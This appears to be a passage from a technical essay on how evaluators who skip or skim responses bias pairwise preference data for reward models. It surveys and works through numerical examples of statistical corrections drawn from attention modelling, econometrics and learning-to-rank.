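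Evaluators also choose what to read first. *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019) analyses people who divide their attention optimally between two options. Someone who starts out more uncertain about one option studies only that one at first. An evaluator who already knows roughly what to expect from one response might therefore read only the other before choosing. In this model, earlier choices are still at least as accurate as later ones, so leaving a response unread need not make a quick choice less accurate.

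Fudenberg and colleagues find that people who are equally uncertain about two options do best by giving both equal attention throughout. This result assumes switching between the options takes no time or effort, which is more realistic for two pictures than for two pages of text.

### Models that combine attention and evidence

Instead of choosing between the two interpretations, researchers can let attention affect how evidence accumulates. The variant by Krajbich and co-authors, known as the *attentional drift-diffusion model*, does this through gaze. If the two options have values r(A) and r(B), the drift towards A is

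κ·[r(A) − θ·r(B)] while the person looks at A,

κ·[θ·r(A) − r(B)] while the person looks at B.

The constant κ sets how fast evidence accumulates. The discount θ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the value of whichever option the person is not looking at. With θ = 1, gaze has no effect and the model becomes the standard drift diffusion model, as *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* points out.

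That paper illustrates the effect of gaze with two options that both have a value of 2 and a discount θ of 0.5. With κ = 1, the drift is 2 − 0.5 × 2 = +1 while the evaluator looks at A and −1 while they look at B. If they spend three-quarters of the time on A, the drift averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. With a bound of 1 and rapid switches between the options, they choose A about 73% of the time, even though the options are equally good. A developer who knew the gaze pattern and θ could correct for this bias.

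One obstacle is that the model depends on the level of the values as well as the difference between them. Adding 100 to both values leaves a Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged, but here it would raise the drift towards A from 1 to 51 while the person looks at A. If both values are −2, looking at A gives a drift of −2 + 1 = −1, which moves the person towards choosing B. The food-choice experiment avoided this by leaving out foods that participants had rated below zero. Evaluators often have to choose between two bad responses, and a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so a developer couldn't use them to work out which way attention would push the choice.

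The model also treats an option the evaluator is not looking at as worth a fraction θ of its true value. That is reasonable for a snack in someone's peripheral vision, but an evaluator who has not read a response does not know its value. For text, θ should be zero until the evaluator has read some of the response, and after that the evaluator's memory of the response should determine θ.

Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025) report in *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* that researchers typically fit the model using an eye tracker's record of where the person looked at each moment and the person's ratings of both options from before the choice. Such ratings are awkward for studying inattention to text, because someone who has properly rated both responses has already read them. Ratings from other evaluators would avoid this problem, but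 their tastes may differ.

Because the exact calculation can take days or weeks for a large dataset, many researchers have replaced the changing drift with its average over the trial, which requires only the share of time spent on each option. Liu and colleagues prove that this shortcut can give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. In their example, which has a single bound and a drift that becomes zero at a set moment, the shortcut always overestimates the drift.

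The error can be large. Suppose the bound is 1, the drift could operate until time 1, and its true value is zero. Let τ be the time at which the total reaches the bound. Maximising the shortcut's likelihood gives an estimate of

[P(τ ≤ 1) + M]/[E + M],

where E is the average of τ with times above 1 counted as zero, and M is the average of 1/τ with times up to 1 counted as zero. For a drift of zero, this is (0.317 + 0.199)/(0.167 + 0.199) = 1.41. The shortcut fails because the average drift depends on when the person stopped, which in turn depends on the evidence they happened to see. Records that show only the total time on each response are therefore not enough.

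Mouse movements are easier to collect than gaze, but they are a poor substitute when responses are short. Chang and colleagues found that mouse and eye positions correlated only weakly for short responses, but strongly for medium and long ones, because people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll.

Researchers could also assume a gaze pattern instead of recording it. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) simulates people who look back and forth between two options and start with either one equally often, with each look lasting 0.3 seconds on average. A developer who made the same assumption could not detect salience, because the assumption implies that neither response attracts more attention.

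Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, combine choices, response times and eye tracking. They asked 30 people to compare mobile phone contracts and recorded how long each person looked at each criterion. In their model, a longer look at a criterion indicates that it matters more to the person, and a quicker choice indicates that the contracts differ more in value. The model also assumes that choices, times and attention are independent of one another once the person's preferences are known. Skipping breaks that assumption, as in the salience example, where the evaluators who read both responses have no preference on average but every choice made by skipping is quick and favours A.

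Recent evidence also casts doubt on the idea that gaze simply influences choice. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, tested two predictions of the attentional model on data from several food-choice experiments. If looking at an option multiplies its value, people's tendency to choose the option they looked at last should be stronger when both options are good. In four datasets, this tendency either did not change significantly or became weaker. The model also predicts that people who choose the food they rated lower should have looked at it for especially long, but no dataset showed a significant difference.

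Zylberberg and colleagues considered a model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. In this model, a person decides, looks at the option they have chosen, and then presses the key. This explains why people tend to choose the option they looked at last, but it does not fully explain why they spend longer looking at the chosen option overall. They conclude that gaze probably reflects both the decision and what happens after it. They also cite experiments in which directing people's gaze to an option made them more likely to choose it, so attention probably has some causal effect on choice.

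Evaluators of text may behave similarly. In PreferRead, most people who re-read anything re-read the response they chose last. If they had already decided by then, a developer who fitted the attentional model to those records would mistake a final check for a cause of the choice and correct for a bias that did not exist.

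## Collecting comparisons so that attention and preference can be separated

Choices from ordinary pairs are not enough to tell whether a response lost on its merits or because few evaluators read it, even with response times. A developer who is still collecting comparisons can instead measure what evaluators read, or vary it at random and see how their choices change.

### Correcting for known reading rates

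If a developer knows how many evaluators considered each response, they can solve the share equation, π = m_A + m·s, for the share who prefer A among those who considered both:

s = (π − m_A)/m.

In the example where neglect reversed the order, 5% of evaluators considered only A, 45% considered only B and 50% considered both, and A won 45% of comparisons. The correction gives A a win rate of (0.45 − 0.05)/0.5 = 80% among evaluators who considered both, which moves the reward gap from −0.20 back to 1.39.

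Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the standard error. With 1,000 comparisons, it is 1.6 percentage points for A's win rate and 3.1 for the corrected share, so the developer needs four times as many comparisons for the same precision. Errors in the reading rates double too. If the developer believes that 10% considered only A and 40% only B, the formula gives 70% instead of 80%. If the developer knows which evaluators read both responses, and not just how many, it is better to use only their verdicts. Those 500 verdicts give the same 80% with a standard error of 1.8 points.

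The correction assumes that evaluators who skipped a response would have judged it as the others did. This assumption is wrong if they skipped it because its opening was bad. Suppose the 45% who considered only B gave up on A because it began by answering the wrong question, and nothing later in the response could have made up for that. Suppose also that the 5% who considered only A had equally good reasons to give up on B. Then only 45% of evaluators prefer A, so the uncorrected reward gap was right and the correction reverses a correct order.

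If the developer assumes nothing about why evaluators skip options, the share who would prefer A after reading both lies between π − m_A and π + m_B, here between 40% and 90%, a range that includes both 45% and 80%. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021) derive similar bounds for insurance customers, letting consideration depend on preference in any way. Their main model requires everyone to consider at least two options, which in a pair would mean reading both. They note that choices carry no information about preferences if there is no limit on how many people may consider just one option, and that a known limit restores some of that information.

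### Measuring what evaluators read

Logs of gaze or mouse movements are the obvious source of reading rates. Collecting them need not be expensive, since De Langis and colleagues paid each person $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, or about 30 cents a pair. Webcam tracking demands more of evaluators. Chang and colleagues had them calibrate the camera in every session and required a tracking accuracy of at least 70%.

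A log records where someone looked, which is not quite the same as what they considered. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before They Choose*, recommend treating eye-tracking data as a correlate of consideration and using it to estimate the probability that an option was considered. A log also doesn't record why someone stopped reading. De Langis and colleagues note that low word coverage can mean either that the evaluator was careless or that one response was plainly inferior.

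Comprehension questions can measure reading without any tracking, if they are unannounced and come after the verdict. Suppose each response has a question with four possible answers, evaluators who read the response always answer correctly, and the rest guess at random. If 66.25% answer correctly about A, the share who considered it is (0.6625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 55%. If 96.25% answer correctly about B, the same formula gives 95%. Since everyone considered at least one response, 5% considered only A, 45% only B and 50% both. The correction requires only these three shares.

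The questions must be easy for anyone who has read the text. If readers get only 90% of them right, the same calculation gives 30% as the share who considered both, and the corrected share who prefer A becomes 91% instead of 80%. A developer can check that the questions are easy enough by giving them to people who have certainly read the text.

Evaluators can also report that they did not consider both responses, through a "cannot judge" answer. This works best if they can choose between separate reasons, because "I did not read both" is evidence about attention, while "I read both and cannot decide" is evidence of a small reward gap. The answer helps even if only some evaluators use it honestly. If half of those who considered only one response admit it, A wins 42.5 of the remaining 75 verdicts per hundred, or 57%, and is ahead again. Evaluators will avoid "cannot judge" if they are paid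 nothing for it, and have a reason to overuse it if they are paid the full rate. If the answer instead means that an evaluator considered neither response, developers can treat it like the default in the lottery experiment, but they then also need choices from menus with a single response.

### Changing what evaluators read

Time limits assigned at random solve one of the worst problems with response times, which is that quick and slow evaluators may want different things. In the earlier example where 60% of evaluators strongly preferred A and 40% slightly preferred B, this alone made A's share fall from 89% among quick choices to 27% among slow ones. Suppose the developer instead stops everyone at an assigned moment, and they choose whichever response the evidence favours so far. With the same drifts of 3 and −0.5, A's share is

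0.6·Φ(3√t) + 0.4·[1 − Φ(0.5√t)],

which is 71% at t = 0.2 and 70% at t = 2. The spurious trend has almost gone. (Both figures are still above 60%, because evaluators with a weak preference for B often get it wrong.)

Randomly assigning time limits makes preference stability true by design, as long as the developer compares evaluators by the limit they were given and not by the time they took. Wei's other assumption, time monotonicity, must still be assumed. Time pressure may affect judgment as well as reading. Horter and colleagues cite research showing that people are more prone to cognitive biases when hurried, so if A does better under a generous limit, evaluators may have read more of it or thought more clearly. Detecting a change of 10 percentage points 80% of the time takes about 390 comparisons under each limit, and the verdicts given under the short limit are of little use for training.

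Required reading does the opposite by bringing everyone as close as possible to full attention. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl required experiment participants to look at a screen of products for at least ten seconds before choosing. Chang and colleagues set a minimum of 90 seconds for a conversation of at least three questions. A minimum time guarantees only that the page was open. A developer who wants evidence that people read the text has to ask questions about it before the verdict, and those questions can influence the verdict. Someone who has just answered a question about the dose in a medical answer will pay more attention to the dose. Reading is also slow, since the average HelpSteer3-Preference comparison takes about four minutes at 240 words a minute.

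Developers could keep the cost down by requiring only some evaluators to go back. Suppose they pick a random fifth of those who skipped a response, have them read it, and ask for a second verdict. The share who prefer A is then

π + m_B × (share of B-only readers who switch to A) − m_A × (share of A-only readers who switch to B).

With switching rates of 80% and 20%, this is 0.45 + 0.36 − 0.01 = 80%. If nobody switches, it stays at 45%, as it should when evaluators skipped a response for good reason. The method therefore works in both cases that look the same under the simple correction. But people may stick to a verdict they have already given, which would make neglect look more justified than it was.

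A gentler approach is to change something that affects attention but not preference. Economists have long used such variables. Advertising is a common choice, though Abaluck and Adams-Prassl doubt that it works only by telling consumers what exists. The developer could randomly show evaluators response A either in full or folded behind a "show more" button. Suppose that unfolding A cuts the share of evaluators who consider only B from 45% to 15% and raises A's win rate from 45% to 69%. The 30% of evaluators whose reading changed account for A's 24-point gain, so 24/30 = 80% of them prefer A.

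This calculation has a great advantage over the correction because it does not assume that readers and skippers have the same tastes. But it covers only the people whose reading the button changed. It leaves out the 15% who ignored A even when it was unfolded, and they may have had good reason to ignore it. It also assumes that unfolding a response does not make anyone read less, and that folding a response does not make it look worse.

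Randomising the responses is not enough to separate attention from preference. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out when preference data support causal conclusions. Which evaluator sees which pair must be unrelated to how that evaluator would judge it. This can fail when people write their own prompts, as in the paper's example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and also like technical answers. Every combination of relevant features must also have some chance of appearing, or a reward model cannot separate the effect of formality, for example, from that of professional subject matter. The paper recommends targeted interventions over opportunistic data collection. Data that met both conditions would show how a change in the text changes evaluators' verdicts, but not whether it does so through attention or preference. If headings win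 votes because evaluators skip plain prose, even a perfect experiment would find that headings cause those votes without showing that the plain prose went unread.

Attention shifters are close to what statisticians call *instrumental variables*, which researchers have begun to apply to AI feedback. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites a framework by Xia and co-authors that uses instrumental variables to remove confounding during alignment. Frauen and colleagues describe the problem more broadly as preference data being selective or missing for reasons related to the answers, and they suggest bounds and sensitivity analysis where the standard assumptions fail.

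### Changing the menu

A developer can infer an order of preference by adding or removing a third response, without measuring what evaluators read. If removing C lowers A's share, the monotonic attention assumption of Cattaneo and colleagues implies that evaluators prefer A to C. For one prompt with three responses, the developer needs choices from all three together and from each of the three pairs. At the earlier figure of about 190 choices per menu, these four menus require about 760 choices. At HelpSteer3-Preference lengths, evaluators who see three responses instead of two also have about 28% more to read, which may itself lead them to neglect some responses. The method reveals no preference if no share falls when a response is removed, and it never reveals the size of a reward gap.

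The other option is to show each response alone and ask for a score. Evaluators then have no competing response to read instead, and they seem to read more thoroughly. In Chang and colleagues' data, people who saw a single response finished it early and had time to reread parts of it. If evaluators assigned to single responses score A above B, but evaluators assigned to the pair mostly choose B, salience is a plausible explanation for the difference.

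Evaluators who score two responses separately may miss some faults that become obvious only beside a better answer. They may use the scale differently or, as in PRISM, give the same exchange very different scores, and a developer has to assume that these differences average out. They also have to read the conversation twice, which adds about 44% to the reading for an average pair.

### Making a response worse on purpose

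Economists studying markets can rarely see which options people considered, but they can see how demand responds to prices. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2019), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, explain how this can separate attention from preference, using an example with two options, one of which everybody considers. People consider the other with probability φ, and a fraction F of them would prefer it at the current price, so its share is φ·F. At a price so favourable that everyone would prefer it, F is 1 and the share equals φ, so the people who still don't choose it must not have considered it.

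Responses have no price, but a developer can plant a fault that anyone who reads both responses will reject. The running example then gives three win rates for A:

| Version shown | Considers only A (5%) | Considers only B (45%) | Considers both (50%) | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | All choose A | All choose B | 80% choose A | 45% |
| Fault planted in B | All choose A | All choose B | All choose A | 55% |
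| Fault planted in A | All choose A | All choose B | All choose B | 5% |

The last row gives m_A = 5%, and the difference between the last two rows gives m = 50%. The share who prefer A is therefore (45 − 5)/(55 − 5) = 80%, calculated without tracking evaluators or asking them questions. However, measuring neglect takes two-thirds of the comparisons, so a developer would want to estimate it for types of response rather than for every pair.

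The fault must not change what people read, so it cannot be in the opening line, but it must be early enough for readers to notice. If some readers overlook it, the developer learns only a lower limit on the share who considered both options. Whether people consider an option must also not depend on their preferences. Barseghyan and colleagues show that if this dependence is arbitrary, the two-option method fails completely, because there are two unknowns and only one observed share. They found signs of such dependence in real insurance choices, where risk-neutral households considered each of the safer policies 15% less often than extremely risk-averse households did.

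Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use smaller changes in price. When people consider every option, demand is symmetric. A one-dollar rise in the price of product A sends as many buyers to product B as a one-dollar rise in the price of B would send to A, because the people who switch in both cases are those who were nearly indifferent between the two. Symmetry can fail if a price also affects attention. For example, many people keep their existing insurance without looking at alternatives until it becomes expensive, so a rise in its price makes them switch more readily than an equal cut in the price of its rivals.

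In the simplest version of their model, people either take a default or "wake up" and consider everything, and only the default's price affects how many wake up. The proportional change in the number awake is

(gain of the alternative when the default gets worse − gain of the default when the alternative gets worse) ÷ share of the alternative.

To apply this to text, suppose evaluators see B in full and open A only if B disappoints them. A wins 40% of the time. Adding a small flaw to B raises A's share by 6 points, and adding the same flaw to A raises B's share by 4. The flaw in B therefore increases the number of evaluators who open A by (6 − 4)/40 = 5%. To estimate what share of evaluators open A, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl add up these changes as the default (here B) gets worse, assuming that everyone looks at the alternatives once the default is bad enough.

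The researchers tested a version in which each product has its own probability of being considered. They had 149 students make 50 choices each from random subsets of ten products, with expensive products appearing more often. They then fitted two models without information about which products had appeared or how often. A standard model, which assumed that students had seen all ten products, estimated the effect of a dollar on utility as −0.054. The model with limited consideration gave −0.157 or −0.196, depending on how they fitted it, close to the −0.173 estimated from the true subsets. The subsets came from the same type of attention rule that the model assumes, so the experiment shows that the method can recover preferences when that rule is right.

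The method has two limitations for reward models. First, it assumes that a flaw matters equally in both responses. If it doesn't, demand will be asymmetric even when every evaluator considers both. Second, the method can't detect neglect that stays constant regardless of what the responses contain. For example, if 5% of evaluators always consider only A and 45% always consider only B, A's share still depends only on the difference in quality, so demand is symmetric.

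### Clicks on results nobody looked at

Search engines face a similar problem. People click on results near the top of the page partly because they never look further down. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects for this by weighting each click by one divided by the probability that the user examined a result in that position. If only 10% of users examine the tenth result, each click on it gets a weight of 10. A relevant result in that position is clicked with probability 0.1, so on average it counts once, the same as a relevant result at the top.

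The proof requires that users have some chance of examining every relevant result, and that this chance depends only on things the developer can observe. To estimate it, Joachims and colleagues swap the top result with a lower one in a small sample of searches. The same result then appears in both positions across different searches, so the ratio of its click rates equals the ratio of the two positions' examination probabilities.

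In simulations, their weighted method kept improving with more clicks, while the unweighted method levelled off. With few clicks, the weighted method did worse because a handful of heavily weighted clicks can dominate its result. Capping the weights helped. The researchers also trained a live search engine for scientific articles on 21 days of clicks, and it significantly outperformed the hand-tuned version.

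*Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) reports a problem with learning examination probabilities from clicks at commercial scale. The learned probabilities did not fall with rank as they should have, perhaps because real logs also contain accidental and malicious clicks. The researchers instead used fixed weights that rose from 1 for the top result to 2.51 for the tenth.

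A developer cannot apply this method directly to pairs. In the running example, 55% of evaluators consider A and 95% consider B. Weighting A's wins by 1/0.55 and B's by 1/0.95 gives 0.82 against 0.58, or a 59% share for A, when the correct share is 80%. Unlike an unexamined search result, which only misses a click, an unread response adds a win for the other response, and no weight based on the winner can remove that effect.

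Weighting does carry over. The developer keeps only the verdicts of people who read both responses, and weights each by one divided by the probability of reading both. Suppose half of the evaluators are experts, who read both responses 80% of the time and prefer A 90% of the time. The others read both 40% of the time and are evenly divided. Overall, 70% prefer A, but among those who read both it is 77%, because experts are over-represented. Weights of 1/0.8 and 1/0.4 bring the figure back to 70%. As in search, this works only if the developer can observe whatever makes people read. The developer cannot weight for a bad opening that puts off exactly the evaluators who would have rejected the response.

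Chang and colleagues instead use reading records to predict which response a person prefers. Language models they trained on these predictions improved by 0.35 points in quality, compared with 0.12 points when the predictions were based on the text alone. This method is useful when nobody states a preference, but the predictions partly favor a response because it was read, and people can read a response because it stands out, even if it isn't good.

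### Giving doubtful verdicts less weight

The method of Horter and colleagues, which multiplies the reward gap by a smaller β when a verdict looks biased, needs no new data. If a language model puts the probability of bias at D, then

β = σ(k·(θ − D)),

where θ is the point at which a verdict starts to look doubtful and k sets how sharply its weight then falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9.

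In their larger experiment, three of every four verdicts were biased. The language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training on the verdicts. Training with the same β for every verdict reduced this to about 1.7%, because a constant factor cannot change which answer has the majority. Adjusting β for each verdict raised accuracy to 67.6%. With this adjustment, accuracy was still 53.5% when five of every six verdicts were biased.

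The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For each of the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method improved results by more than 80 percentage points over training with a constant β. For the four that the judge identified less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 percentage point.

Inattention probably belongs with those four, since it may leave no trace in the chosen response. In the running example, B leads by 40 points among people who read only one response, and A leads by 30 among those who read both. A filter that discarded just over a quarter of the verdicts from the first group and kept all those from the second would put A ahead overall. A filter that discarded verdicts from both groups at the same rate would leave B ahead, however strict it was.

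A developer can also look for verdicts affected by inattention by estimating their effect on the reward model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each piece of feedback helps or harms a reward model's performance, and uses this to detect common biases among evaluators. To detect inattention this way, a developer would have to measure performance on a separate set of comparisons in which evaluators had demonstrably read both responses. Ordinary comparisons contain the same neglect, so a verdict that reflects it would appear to help.
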